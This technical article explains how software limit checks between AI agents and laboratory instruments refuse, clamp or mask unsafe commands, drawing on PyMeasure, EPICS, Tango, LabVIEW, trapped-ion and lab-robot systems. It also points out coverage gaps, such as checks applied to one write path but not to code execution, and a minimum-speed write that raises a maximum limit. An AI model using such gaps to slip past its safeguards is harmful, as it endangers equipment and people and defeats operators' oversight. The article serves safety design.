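# Refusing or clamping unsafe instrument commands from AI agents in the laboratory

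## The limit check between an AI agent and an instrument

In a self-driving laboratory, software called the agent chooses experiments and sends commands to automated equipment, which carries them out. The results guide the agent's next choice. Some agents are large language models, which read results and write commands as text. Others are reinforcement-learning policies, programs that have learned by trial and reward which action to take in a given situation, or numerical optimisers, which search for the best combination of settings. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), language-model agents reduce the custom software that such a laboratory needs but raise the required standard of reliability. A wrong command to an instrument can do more harm than a false statement in a text, because it can damage equipment, waste scarce material or create a hazard.

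Many laboratories place a limit check between the agent and the instrument. A limit check is software, or firmware built into the instrument, that compares each command with a set of limits before the instrument acts on it. If a command falls outside the limits, the limit check can refuse it and return an error to the agent, or replace the requested value with a nearby one that the limits allow. The two responses leave the apparatus in different conditions and give the agent different information.

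Suppose a reactor holds substance A, and the agent requests a temperature of 110 °C while a pump doses 60 mL of substance B at 2.0 mL/min, which takes 30 minutes. The temperature limit is 80 °C because one of the reactor's seals tolerates no more than that. Since the limit is based only on the seal, it gives no information about how A and B react at any temperature.

### From the agent to the hardware and back

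The 110 °C in this request is a setpoint, a target value that the instrument's own controller works to reach and then hold. The reactor heats toward it over the minutes after the command is sent.

*PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a software layer that carries an AI agent's commands to the instruments in a self-driving laboratory. The agent first lists the available machines and the commands each one accepts. It then writes a protocol, a file of commands with their parameters, and submits it through a command-line interface. Before anything reaches the hardware, PUDA checks that each command exists and has the inputs it needs, and that those inputs are of the right type and within the allowed ranges. A messaging system carries the command to a small program running near the instrument, and that program calls the driver, which translates a general command such as "dispense 2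 mL" into instructions for a particular model of pump. Engineers review the driver before the experiment, and the agent cannot rewrite it during a run.

The reply returns by the same route. It contains a status, a completion time, any data and, after a failure, an error code or message. PUDA logs the reply with the command's name, its step number and the time. The agent uses the reply to plan its next command.

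A limit check can sit at several points between the agent and the instrument, and one command may pass through more than one check. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, connected a language-model agent to a liquid chromatography-mass spectrometry instrument, which separates a sample into its components and identifies them by mass. The laboratory server first checked each request against the limits a researcher had approved for the campaign, such as the injection volume and the total number of injections. A separate service on the instrument's own computer then checked the measurement method, the length of the queue and whether the instrument was free. Out of 465 tool calls by the agent, the software refused or deferred 12, nine on the server and three on the instrument's computer. The reasons were missing permission, duplicate requests and a busy instrument.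 None of the 12 involved a physical setting outside its range, so the campaign shows the route a refusal takes but did not test how the checks handle an out-of-range value.

Some agents have more direct access to physical settings. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) describes Osprey, an agent platform in use at the Advanced Photon Source, a particle accelerator in Illinois that produces X-rays for research. The accelerator's control system has a few million channels, each a single quantity that software can read or write. The agent there mostly reads channels. Where the facility permits writing, the agent can send setpoints itself, and software checks whether each setpoint's channel is on a list of permitted channels and whether its value is within that channel's limits.

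### Requested, applied and measured values

One setting can have three different values at the same moment. The requested value is what the agent asked for. The applied value is the setpoint the instrument holds. The measured value is what a sensor reads.

The documentation of SECoP, a protocol for controlling the furnaces, cryostats and similar equipment that surround a sample in an experiment, distinguishes these values. In an example on the page *Messages*, a request to change a temperature target to 15.0 is followed by an update in which the temperature is 15.3. The page *read, change* specifies that the reply to such a request is either "changed" or "error_change", and describes software reading the set value back from the hardware. In a description of SECoP from the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, the "changed" reply carries the value read back. That reply does not mean that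 the sample has reached its new temperature. According to the page *Modules*, a new target usually puts the equipment into a "busy" state while it moves towards that target. The same page uses "setpoint" only for a separate intermediate value, which rises or falls gradually when the equipment follows a ramp.

It is normal for the measured value to differ from the requested value, because heating takes time and sensors have errors. If the applied value differs from the requested value, something between the agent and the hardware has changed the command. An agent that sees only its request and a sensor reading may be unable to tell these situations apart.

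Some interfaces make the comparison automatically. In *La Agente Óptima*, Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) connected an agent to RAISE, a platform that mixes liquids and measures the angle at which a droplet meets a surface. The interface compares the formulation the platform returns with the one the agent submitted and releases the measurement only if they match.

### The safe set

The safe set is the collection of all combinations of settings that the limits allow. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, gives each limit a function h that is zero at the limit, positive on the safe side and negative on the unsafe side. For the reactor's seal, h = 80 − T, where T is the temperature in °C. A request for 110 °C gives h = −30 and fails. With several limits, a combination x belongs to the safe set S only if it satisfies all of them at once:

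S = {x : h₁(x) ≥ 0, h₂(x) ≥ 0, …}

If each limit applies to a single setting, as Osprey's channel limits do, any allowed temperature can be combined with any allowed dosing rate. A joint limit excludes some of these combinations, for instance by setting a maximum dosing rate that depends on the temperature. The reactor in the example has a temperature limit but no joint limit.

Limits can also depend on what the apparatus is doing. *LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic laboratory where the software blocks a command to pick up the pH meter while the robot arm is holding a test tube, but allows it once the arm is empty.

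A limit check can apply only the rules its developers wrote into it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks control which actions reach the instrument and do not assess whether a proposed experiment is hazardous. A check can also stop a harmless command. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) distinguish safe actions from those that software can verify as safe, which may be only some of the safe ones.

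### Possible responses to an out-of-range command

The simplest response is to refuse the command and return an error to the sender. Möller and colleagues designed RoBridge, their interface to a flow-chemistry robot, to return explanations with its refusals. For example, if a request contains an unknown parameter name, RoBridge returns a list of valid names. They wanted faulty experiments to fail before using up reagent and instrument time. Wang and colleagues' system also halts a blocked action and returns a structured record of the violation, which the agent uses to make a new plan.

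Clamping sets each out-of-range number in a command to its nearest limit instead of refusing the command. The software may then report to the sender only that the command succeeded (a silent clamp), or report that it changed the value, preferably including the new value (a reported clamp).

The limit check can also discard the request and apply a fallback that engineers chose in advance, such as switching the heater off and stopping the pump. The fallback is the same whether the agent asked for 81 °C or 300 °C.

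Action masking gives the agent only safe options to choose from, so no command needs changing afterwards. The light source in Möller and colleagues' robot comes close to this. It accepts only certain intensities, and RoBridge publishes them as a list instead of giving the agent a range that it could violate. For settings that vary continuously, Krasowski and colleagues rescale the agent's output so that its maximum matches the top of the safe range. Masking requires more computation in advance than the other responses, because the software must work out a whole set of safe options for the current state rather than judge a single command.

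Applied to the request for 110 °C, the responses have these results:

| Response | Temperature setting | Dosing of B | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Previous setting | Depends on how the agent sent the request | An error |
| Silent clamp | 80 °C | 60 mL at 2.0 mL/min | "Success" |
| Reported clamp | 80 °C | 60 mL at 2.0 mL/min | A notice that 80 °C has replaced 110 °C |
| Fixed fallback | Heater off | Pump off | An error or a notice, depending on the design |
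| Action masking | A value up to 80 °C that the agent selects | As the agent selects | A list of options beforehand, then "success" |

The two clamps put the reactor in the same condition and differ only in the reply. The result of a refusal depends on how the agent sent its request. If temperature and dosing were in one command, neither takes effect. If they were in separate commands, the limit check refuses the temperature but may let the dosing start, since 2.0 mL/min is within limits.

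A laboratory can choose different responses for different rules. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) translates written laboratory rules into checks that run while a robot works, and each check passes, modifies or blocks the action. Every rule has a field that specifies the intervention. For example, a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, specifies blocking.

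Krasowski and colleagues surveyed reinforcement learning methods that guarantee safety during both training and use, and sorted them into replacement, projection and masking. Their function φ(s, a) equals 1 if software has verified that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. Replacement substitutes a safe action for one with φ = 0, using either a fixed fail-safe or a random draw from the verified actions. Projection selects the safe action closest to the requested one by some measure of distance, and clamping is its simplest form. Masking lets the agent choose only from actions with φ = 1.

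This scheme has no separate category for outright refusal, in which the instrument keeps its previous setting and the agent gets an error. For an instrument that holds a setpoint, refusal differs from replacing the command with "taking no action", which Krasowski and colleagues note is usually one of the available actions and is most often represented by a row of zeros. Sending zero to a heater would ask for 0 °C or cut its power, depending on the device, whereas a refusal leaves it running as before. The previous setting passed the limit check when the agent first sent it, possibly under different conditions, and refusing a later command does not check it again.

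### When no person watches the display

A chemist who enters 110 °C at a control panel and then sees 80 °C on the display can tell that something has changed the setting. *Safe-SDL* argues that traditional laboratory safety relies on having someone present who can recognise problems, such as the first signs of a reaction running out of control, and step in. Möller and colleagues similarly observe that unattended equipment can fail in ways that an operator in the room would notice. An agent working remotely cannot see whether a vial is full, so RoBridge requires a technician at the bench to certify the vial layout before any chemistry starts.

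These unsupervised periods can be long. In Liu and colleagues' campaign, the agent submitted 13 samples for measurement and analysed 16 results during 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from a researcher. A background program woke the agent whenever new results arrived, and the agent reread the saved records each time instead of relying on the earlier conversation. An agent working this way knows about the apparatus only what the replies and records contain. Informative errors proved useful when the agent tried to start an injection before the researcher had enabled it to do so. The software refused, and the agent posted the request in the shared project room for the researcher to review.

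In the reactor example, if the limit check refuses the 110 °C request with an error, the agent gets no yield but can tell that the reaction did not run at 110 °C. If the check instead clamps the temperature to 80 °C and reports the change, the agent can assign the yield to 80 °C. Without that report, it would reasonably assign the same yield to 110 °C. If the yield is poor, the agent may then conclude that 110 °C was too hot and request 100 °C, which the check would also clamp to 80 °C.

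## What instrument software does with an out-of-range value

Common laboratory software already refuses some out-of-range commands and clamps others. Often one word in a driver or one field in a configuration file determines which happens, and an agent that sends commands through the software usually cannot see that setting.

### PyMeasure's validators

PyMeasure is a Python package for controlling laboratory instruments. A PyMeasure driver defines each setting as a property, so assigning a number to the property sends a command to the device. The driver's developer can attach a validator, a function that examines the number before PyMeasure sends it. PyMeasure's *Writing properties* gives the example of a program that requests 100 V from an instrument that accepts −1 V to 1 V.

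If the validator is `strict_range`, the program gets the error "Value of 100 is not in range [-1,1]" and the instrument receives nothing. With `truncated_range`, PyMeasure sends the command for 1 V and the program gets no error. For the reactor, with limits of 20 °C and 80 °C, `strict_range` would reject the 110 °C request with an error that contains both limits, which is enough for the agent to choose an allowed temperature. `truncated_range` would silently clamp the request to 80 °C.

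In PyMeasure's example, a program that reads the voltage afterwards gets 1.0, so an agent that reads each setting back would find the change. This depends on the driver, because PyMeasure also lets developers define properties that a program can set but not read. PyMeasure's developers now recommend strict validators by default, and truncating ones only where someone wants silent clipping and has described it in the property's documentation. A language-model agent could use that documentation if it has access to the driver's code, but a numerical optimiser could not.

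For instruments that accept only certain values, PyMeasure offers `truncated_discrete_set`. According to PyMeasure's *Validator functions*, it replaces a value outside the set with the next larger value in the set. In the documentation's example, an instrument has voltage ranges of 10 mV, 100 mV and 1 V, and a request for 80 mV selects the 100 mV range. A request for 12 mV would also select 100 mV, although 10 mV is much closer.

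Rounding up makes sense for a voltage range, which has to be large enough for the voltage. On a heater, it adds heat the agent did not ask for. If a heater accepts 25, 40, 60 and 80 °C, a request for 41 °C would set it to 60 °C, even though 40 °C is only one degree away. A later check against the same limits would pass, because 60 °C is an allowed setting. If a request is above the highest setting, the code in PyMeasure's *validators.py* returns the highest setting, so 110 °C would become 80 °C.

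PyMeasure also has a validator, `modular_range`, for quantities that repeat, such as angles. With a maximum of 360, it turns 370° into 10°, which is the same direction. If a developer used it for a heater with a maximum of 80 °C, a request for 110 °C would become 30 °C.

### EPICS outputs and motors

Large research facilities often run their equipment through a shared control system instead of separate drivers. Osprey's *Control System Integration* lists connectors for three such systems, EPICS, Tango and LabVIEW, so the limits in any of them may apply to a setpoint from an Osprey agent.

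EPICS, the Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System, represents each quantity as a record with named fields. An analog output record sends a number, such as a temperature setpoint, to a device. According to EPICS's *Analog Output Record (ao)*, when a program writes a new number to the record's VAL field, EPICS clips it to the range between two other fields, DRVL and DRVH, and copies the result back into VAL. If DRVH is 80, a request for 110 leaves 80 in VAL. An agent that reads VAL afterwards gets the applied value, but the record no longer contains the requested one. EPICS clips only if DRVH is greater than DRVL, so it does not clip when both are still zero.

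Another field, OROC, limits how far the output can move each time EPICS processes the record. Suppose the heater is at 25 °C and OROC is 5. The request for 110 °C then sets VAL, the target, to 80 and OVAL, the value sent to the device, to 30, so for a time the requested, target and applied values all differ.

The limits shown on a display may also differ from those the software enforces. Lange (2024), on the EPICS mailing list, distinguishes the drive limits, which clip the output, from a separate pair of fields that only give display programs a range to draw. An agent that mistook the display range for the real limits could avoid settings that are allowed.

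EPICS users have debated whether an analog output should clamp out-of-range values. In *AO Record*, a message to the EPICS mailing list, Kasemir (2002) described an operator who wants to raise a setting from 0.5 to 0.6 but types 60. With limits of 0 and 10, the clamp moves the output to 10. He proposed a field with two options, "Clamp" and "Reject", where "Reject" would keep the old value and let the operator try again. "Clamp" would remain the default so that existing installations would behave as before.

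In a follow-up message, *AO* (2002), Kasemir points out that EPICS sends no update when a record's value has not changed. If the output is already at its upper limit and a user enters a higher value, the record does not change, and some display programs keep showing the number the user typed. An agent that waits for updates instead of reading the record could likewise mistake the value it requested for the actual one once the reactor is at 80 °C.

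The proposed field does not appear in the record's reference page. When a user asked in 2015 how to make an analog output ignore out-of-range values, Andrew, another member of the mailing list, suggested a workaround using alarms. The engineer sets an alarm threshold equal to the drive limit, gives that alarm the severity "invalid", and configures the record not to drive its output while the severity is invalid. However, according to the documentation, EPICS clips the number and stores it in VAL before it checks the alarms. VAL would then contain 80 while the heater stayed at its previous setting, and only the alarm would show that the command had not gone through.

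According to *Motor Record and related software*, an EPICS motor does not move if its target position is outside the soft limits, which are set in software rather than by switches at the ends of the track. The motor record sets its LVIO field to 1 to indicate the violation. For speeds, the record clamps the value instead of refusing it, and the documentation describes out-of-range speeds as "silently forced" into the allowed range. An agent that requests an excessive speed would therefore find no flag for it.

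People at these facilities had practical reasons for both refusing and clamping. Rivers (2002) thought refusal was generally right for motors because an invalid position is probably an operator's mistake. The week before, however, he had changed the program for a monochromator, which selects one wavelength from a beam, so that the device would move to the limit whenever a calculated position lay beyond it. Rutherford Appleton Laboratory's *PV with a limited range* recommends drive limits for a similar reason: a script that requests too much gets the largest possible value and can "do the best possible". An agent can make either kind of request, by misplacing a decimal point or by calculating an optimum slightly past the limit.

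### Tango, LabVIEW and IVI drivers

Tango, another control system for research facilities, calls each quantity an attribute. An attribute can have a minimum and a maximum for the values that programs write to it, but neither is set by default, according to Tango Controls' *4/Attribute* (2019). In the source code of a version that Debian distributes, Tango refuses a value below a set minimum or above a set maximum and raises an exception.

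A program written in LabVIEW, NI's graphical programming environment, can display a numeric control, a box where a user types a setting. NI's *changing data ranges of numeric controls and indicators* describes two responses to a number outside the control's limits. "Ignore" accepts the number without changing or flagging it, and "Coerce" clamps it. If a control has a minimum of 3, a maximum of 10 and an increment of 2, LabVIEW can coerce 0 to 3, 6 to 7 and 100 to 10. In *Numeric control limits should default to "Coerce"*, a proposal on NI's forum, a user complains that "Ignore" is the default, so someone can enter new limits and forget that they have no effect under "Ignore".

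A LabVIEW programmer can also build the check into the program. NI's *In Range and Coerce* describes a function with two outputs, the coerced number and a true-or-false value for whether the original was in range. If the programmer connects only the coerced number, the program clamps the value silently. It can report the change or refuse the command if the true-or-false output is connected too.

These systems also differ in how they handle NaN, the standard code for "not a number", which a numerical optimiser can produce after a failed calculation such as zero divided by zero. Tango's code and PyMeasure's `strict_range` raise an exception. LabVIEW's function marks NaN as out of range but passes it on unchanged through the coerced output. PyMeasure's `truncated_range` returns the lower limit, because every comparison with NaN is false and the lower limit is the last option in the code. With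 a lower limit of 20 °C, the experiment would then run at 20 °C as if the calculation had succeeded.

The Interchangeable Virtual Instruments (IVI) standard gives instruments of the same type a common set of driver commands. Nimbus is a tool for generating IVI drivers. According to its *Property Range Checking Editor*, a generated driver can raise an out-of-range exception for a continuous setting. For a setting with a list of allowed values, the developer chooses whether the driver rounds an intermediate value up, rounds it down or returns an error.

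| Software | Response to an out-of-range value | What the sender receives |
|---|---|---|
| PyMeasure, `strict_range` | Refusal | An error with the value and the limits |
| PyMeasure, `truncated_range` | Nearest limit | No error |
| PyMeasure, `truncated_discrete_set` | Next larger allowed value, or the largest | No error |
| EPICS analog output | Nearest drive limit | The limit, on reading VAL |
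| EPICS motor position | No movement | A violation flag in LVIO |
| EPICS motor speed | Nearest limit | No notice |
| Tango attribute with limits | Refusal | An exception |
| LabVIEW control, typed value | "Ignore": accepted; "Coerce": nearest allowed value | No flag under "Ignore"; the new number under "Coerce" |
| LabVIEW In Range and Coerce | Nearest limit | True or false, if the programmer connects that output |
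| Nimbus IVI driver, continuous setting | Refusal, if the user has enabled checking | An exception |

### Checks that cover only some routes

A command can reach hardware by more than one route, and a limit check may cover only some of them. LabVIEW's "Ignore" and "Coerce" options apply to values that a user enters but not to values that a program sets. A control that lowers a chemist's entry of 110 °C to 80 °C would accept 110 °C from an agent's program unless the programmer had added a separate check.

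Carnis fixed a similar gap in a laboratory's graphical interface, which checked limits when a user clicked the up and down arrows but accepted any typed number (*attributeDeviceDisplayWidget.py*). On the Tango forum, Zibi described an attribute that changes as a side effect of other operations, without anyone writing to it (*How to retrieve the attribute range limits within the server*). His own code had to compare the value with the limits.

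The Nimbus driver checks whether a value is in range only if the end user has turned range checking on, either when starting the driver or later. Two laboratories with the same driver and instrument can therefore get different responses to the same command.

Osprey runs its own check of channel limits before a setpoint reaches the control system. According to its *Architecture Overview*, this check also covers step size and applies to the agent's `channel_write` command but not to `execute`, which the agent uses to run code. For generated code, *Osprey* (2025) describes other safeguards, including an isolated environment and mandatory approval of hardware writes.

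### Limits that change with other settings

An agent may also be using outdated limits. PyMeasure's documentation includes a power supply whose range is −1 V to 1 V in one mode and 0 V to 1 V in another. When the program switches from the first mode to the second, the driver replaces the limits, and a request for −0.5 V, which was valid before, fails. The driver stores the new limits in attributes that programs can set but not read, so an agent cannot look them up there.

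In the EPICS motor record, if a program sets the minimum speed above the current maximum, EPICS raises the maximum to match. For example, if the maximum is 10 mm/s and a program writes 20 mm/s to the minimum, the command succeeds and both become 20 mm/s. An agent that can set the minimum speed can therefore raise the maximum without writing to it.

IVI power supplies have a related problem with their output ranges. A program selects the voltage range and the current range with separate commands, and NI's *Configure Output Range* warns that setting one can invalidate an earlier setting of the other. For example, a supply might deliver up to 20 V at 2 A, or up to 8 V at 5 A. Suppose an agent selects the 5 A range and then the 20 V range. Each is valid on its own, but the supply cannot provide both, so the second command invalidates the first. If the agent keeps a list of successful commands,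 the list now includes a current range that is no longer in force. Sending the commands in the opposite order could leave the supply in a different state.

### A strict driver above clamping firmware

When a command passes through more than one check, the limits may differ. Suppose the reactor's driver uses `strict_range` with an upper limit of 100 °C, while the heater's firmware clamps anything above 80 °C. The driver rejects a request for 110 °C with an error. It accepts a request for 90 °C, but the firmware then sets the heater to 80 °C without returning an error. After the first error, the agent has reason to expect one for every out-of-range request, and so to conclude that the reactor is at 90 °C.

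Loading the wrong driver can cause mismatched limits. PyMeasure's documentation lists separate driver classes for three signal sources in the same family, with maximum frequencies of 1, 3 and 9 GHz. If a laboratory loaded the 9 GHz class for the 1 GHz model, the strict check would pass frequencies up to nine times the model's maximum, and what happened next would depend on the firmware. Hardware between the controller and the instrument can also clamp values. Rockwell Automation's *Limits view parameters* describes an output module that keeps its signal within a configured range even when the controller commands a value outside it.

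In the reverse arrangement, if the driver clamps 110 °C to 100 °C and the firmware refuses anything above 80 °C, the heater keeps its previous setting. An error message from the firmware would refer to 100 °C, a temperature the agent never requested.

That error may also fail to reach the agent. Many instruments accept text commands in SCPI, a standard language that includes a "data out of range" error. However, the program may have to query the instrument for errors after sending a command, and PyMeasure drivers do this only if the developer enables the `check_set_errors` option. Without it, the firmware can refuse a command while the driver reports no problem. The agent would then act as if the reactor were heating to a new temperature when its setpoint had not changed.

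Reading a setting back does not always resolve the uncertainty, because the answer depends on which layer supplies it. When an EPICS analog output record applies its own drive limits, its VAL field contains the clamped number. Baily (2014), replying to a question on the EPICS mailing list, describes a design in which the driver below the record clamps the value instead. VAL then keeps the number the user entered, and users do not see the change unless the engineer provides a separate channel that reads the value from the device. With a request for 110 °C and a limit of 80 °C, VAL would contain 80 in the first design and 110 in the second.

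Some systems can detect or report a clamp in a lower layer. OPC UA, an industrial communication standard, allows a reply that the device accepted a value but clamped it, and programs can read this through the property described in OPC Labs' *Clamped Property (UAWriteResult)*. Tango Controls' *Attribute alarms* describes how Tango can raise an alarm when the value it reads differs from the value a program set. Tango makes this comparison only after an engineer sets how large the difference may be and how long it may last.

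The permitted time has to be longer than the apparatus normally takes to reach its target, or ordinary heating would also set off the alarm. If the reactor takes 20 minutes to heat, an alarm for the clamped 110 °C request could not go off until at least 20 minutes had passed. If dosing began when the agent sent the request, at least 40 of the 60 mL of substance B would be in the reactor by then.

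## What a refusal does to a running experiment

After a refusal, the instrument keeps its existing setpoint and the agent receives an error. Unlike a silent clamp, a refusal leaves no altered value that an alarm could detect. The experiment still runs under whatever conditions the earlier setpoint produces.

Suppose the reactor is holding substance A at 60 °C when the agent requests 110 °C. The limit check returns an error, and the heater stays at 60 °C until the agent reads the error and sends another command. If this takes five minutes, substance A spends five extra minutes at 60 °C, which may matter if it decomposes slowly at that temperature.

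### The last setting stays in force

If a command asks for a single action, such as dispensing 2 mL, refusing it means nothing happens. But if a pump is already running at 2.0 mL/min, refusing a new command leaves it running, and it adds another 2 mL for every minute the agent takes to respond to the error.

A refusal also does not interrupt a change already in progress. If a reactor heating to 60 °C has reached 40 °C when the limit check refuses a request for 110 °C, the reactor continues heating to 60 °C. An agent that looked only at the thermometer would see the temperature rising, as if the instrument had accepted its request. The agent needs the error, or the setpoint read back from the heater, to know that heating will stop at 60 °C.

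### Errors an agent can use

PUDA can refuse a command before an experiment starts or in the middle of one. The agent can ask PUDA to validate a whole protocol in advance, and PUDA validates the command structure again when the run begins. An error found at this stage only delays the experiment. But Ren and colleagues leave device-specific limits, among other safeguards, to each device's driver, which receives each command only when its turn comes. If the driver refuses step 7, steps 1 to 6 have already changed the apparatus.

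Ren and colleagues call PUDA's commands "atomic", meaning that each command specifies one clearly defined action for a device. This lets PUDA record exactly which step failed. The term does not imply that a protocol runs either completely or not at all.

After an error, the agent can look up the machine's current state, so it does not have to guess which setting is still in force. It can also reset the device, if the driver includes a reset command, and revise the protocol. Ren and colleagues have used PUDA for sample handling, materials synthesis and device measurements, but they do not report how often agents recover from a refusal.

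For LabEvolver, the robotic laboratory that blocks picking up a pH meter with a full hand, Wang and colleagues write the safety gate as a product of three tests:

Γ(s, a) = Γ_intf(s, a) ∧ Γ_proc(s, a) ∧ Γ_phys(s, a)

Here s is the laboratory's state, a is the proposed action, and ∧ means "and". The interface test, Γ_intf, checks that the command is well formed. Γ_proc checks that it fits the experiment's progress, and Γ_phys checks that it is physically feasible. Each test gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so a single failure blocks the action.

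Wang and colleagues tested the system on a robot that had to bring a solution to pH 5 by adding reagents. They compared four configurations, each with three language models. "Act" chose actions directly, while "ReAct" also reasoned between actions. The other two used LabEvolver's full system for tracking the laboratory and planning, one without a memory of earlier trials and one with a memory that included diagnoses of blocked actions. Each average in the table combines three reported results, one per model.

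| Configuration | Reached pH 5 | Reagent additions | Refusals | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 of 3 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 11.2 |
| ReAct | 3 of 3 | 5.67 | 1.67 | 25.8 |
| LabEvolver without memory | 3 of 3 | 4.67 | 6.00 | 25.0 |
| LabEvolver with memory | 3 of 3 | 2.33 | 0.67 | 13.4 |

According to the paper's abstract, LabEvolver reduced completion time by 48.2% and refusals by 60.0% compared with ReAct, so these figures reflect the benefit of LabEvolver's planning and memory. The paper does not compare runs with and without the gate in any of its four configurations, so the results do not show how many accidents the gate prevented.

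A low number of refusals does not by itself show that a run succeeded. Act had as few refusals as LabEvolver with memory but never reached the target. The gate refused 15 actions from the Qwen model without memory, which still reached pH 5 after seven additions and about 39 minutes. With memory, the gate refused two actions, and the model reached pH 5 after two additions and about 10 minutes. The refusals alone cannot account for the difference in time, because the longer run also included five more additions.

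In a harder task with targets for both pH and electrical conductivity, relevant experience reduced the number of additions from 21 to 11 and eliminated refusals. Both tasks are easy tests of how a refusal affects an experiment, because a beaker of solution can usually be left standing while an agent makes a new plan.

### Refusing a whole script or a single line

Agents often send several commands together as a script. Suppose a script starts the stirrer, sets the reactor to 110 °C, waits 20 minutes and then doses substance B. With atomic refusal, the limit check rejects the entire script because 110 °C is out of range, and the stirrer never starts. If the software checks each line as it runs, the stirrer is already on when the check refuses the temperature. The script may then stop, or it may continue and dose B into a reactor that is still at 60 °C, where unreacted B could build up and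 release its heat later.

*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of atomic refusal in a trapped-ion experiment, which holds charged atoms in a vacuum with electric fields and manipulates them with lasers. The ARTIQ control system times the lasers, voltages and radio-frequency signals to the nanosecond. The agent writes new ARTIQ scripts instead of choosing from a library.

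A filter first screens the script for forbidden operations, then runs it in a simulator on a separate computer. The simulator lists every operation the script would perform. The filter compares each frequency, amplitude, phase, voltage and pulse with the limits for that device. If any value is out of range, the filter blocks the script before any of it reaches the apparatus.

Each approved script receives a single-use token that is valid only for that exact script, so the agent cannot change a number after approval. The filter blocks a script and refers it to a person if the script uses a device with no configured limits or if the simulator is unavailable.

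At Duke University, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 used this system to build a five-stage calibration procedure, from cooling the ions to measuring how long they keep their quantum state, and needed the operator's advice in only one stage. In tests at the University of Maryland on control hardware without ions, the filter approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts in a control set. Across the full campaign of 1,932 scripts and about 250 other tests, the filter enforced its configured limits, but Wang, Qi and colleagues found gaps in what it covers.

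They attribute the absence of false rejections to the filter's fixed rules, which involve no language model. Fixed rules always produce the same decision for the same script. However, they would also reject a legitimate script every time if someone had set a limit too low, so the result also depends on the limits having suited these calibrations.

Atomic refusal requires the software to determine in advance everything a script will do. A trapped-ion script can choose its next pulse based on a measurement it has just made, but the simulator always returns a photon count of zero and follows only the branch for that result. The filter therefore rejects scripts it detects using measurements in this way. Checking every branch soon becomes impractical because each yes-or-no measurement can double the number of paths, so ten measurements could produce 1,024.

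Unlike the Duke calibrations, many chemical procedures need such branches. In LabEvolver's pH task, the size of each addition depends on the latest pH reading, so no one could list all the additions beforehand. Checking one action at a time suits such procedures better, but a refusal can then leave one half finished.

Atomic refusal also covers only the script the agent submits. In another experiment at Duke, the agent cancelled magnetic noise from the power line by programming a separate waveform generator, then measured the effect through ARTIQ. The simulator does not include the generator, so a person has to authorise commands sent to it. If the filter blocked a new waveform but approved the measurement script, the measurement would run with the old waveform.

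The filter does not check settings left over from an earlier run. For trapped ions, keeping those settings is often best. Switching off the radio-frequency field that confines the ions would release them all and force a full reload, so the system requires human approval for that command. A fallback that switched everything off after each refusal would also release the ions each time.

When software checks commands as they run, a configuration setting may determine what happens after a refusal. Osprey's *Add a Connector* describes a limit check whose `on_violation` setting has the options "error", which raises an exception, and "skip". An exception ends a Python script unless the script handles it. If "skip" drops the write and lets the script continue, as its name suggests, the reactor script would go on to dose B. The same could happen with "error" if the agent's code caught the exception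 and continued.

Computer-controlled machine tools offer a similar choice. By default, a command beyond a software limit halts the feed motion of all axes until someone resets the controller, as described in Beckhoff's *Error reaction for command value based software limit monitoring (P-CHAN-00147)*. Halting all the axes prevents the tool from cutting the wrong shape, as it could if only one axis stopped. An engineer can instead configure chosen axes to give only a warning while machining continues.

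### When refusing to act is unsafe

A refusal protects the apparatus only if the apparatus is already safe and will stay that way. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that most safeguards for AI agents overlook this. In their example, an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed, and refusing to steer may cause a crash.

They propose a guardrail that looks ahead. It contains a monitor, which predicts whether an action would still leave a way to avoid failure, and a fallback policy, which takes over if the monitor predicts that it would not. The calculation behind both is:

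V(z) = max over π of [ min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(s_t) ]

The margin ℓ measures how far the state s_t is from failure at time t, and is negative after a failure. The policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and z is the agent's information about the current situation. V is the smallest margin that will occur if the agent follows the best available policy from now on. If V is negative, no sequence of actions can prevent a failure.

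For the reactor's 80 °C limit, ℓ = 80 − T. At 78 °C the margin is 2, so the reactor is within its limit. But if the reaction is releasing heat so fast that the temperature would reach 83 °C even with full cooling, V is −3 and it is already too late to keep the reactor within its limit. A check that only compares setpoints with fixed limits would not detect this.

Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model as a guardrail, ReGuard, and tested it in three simulated settings. In the first, an agent steered a car moving at constant speed past two obstacles by choosing left, right or straight ahead. In the second, a shopping agent had to bring a cart below $50 before checkout and could remove only a limited number of items. In the third, the agent gave written advice to a driver played by another language model. One version of this driver followed advice only if it seemed urgent.

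| Simulated setting | Comparison | Success without ReGuard | Success with ReGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 77.3% |
| Driving | Policy with full access to the simulated state | 85.2% | 77.3% |
| Shopping | Llama-3.1-8B | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Advice to a driver | Driver without advice | 44.9% | 64.2% |
| Advice to a driver who needs urgency | Driver without advice | 26.4% | 41.6% |

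The shopping results come from only eight starting carts, so 87.5% means seven successes and 62.5% means five. In the advice setting, ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering action, so ReGuard only had to persuade the driver to take it.

Only the driving tests included refusal as a baseline. Pandya and colleagues trained a version of LlamaGuard, an existing safety monitor, to flag dangerous steering, and the simulation stopped whenever it did so. This produced the lowest failure rate of all the guardrails, but the success rate was no higher than without one. The failure rate was low only because each run ended before the crash, so the experiment did not measure how many crashes refusal would cause. The claim that refusal can cause crashes rests on the fact that a moving car does not stop when software rejects a steering command.

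The driving tests also showed that a fallback has to start early enough to work. Adding a recovery policy to LlamaGuard brought little improvement, because the monitor considered only whether the next action would cause a crash. By the time it intervened, the car often could no longer avoid one. A laboratory that turned on emergency cooling only at 79 °C could have the same problem.

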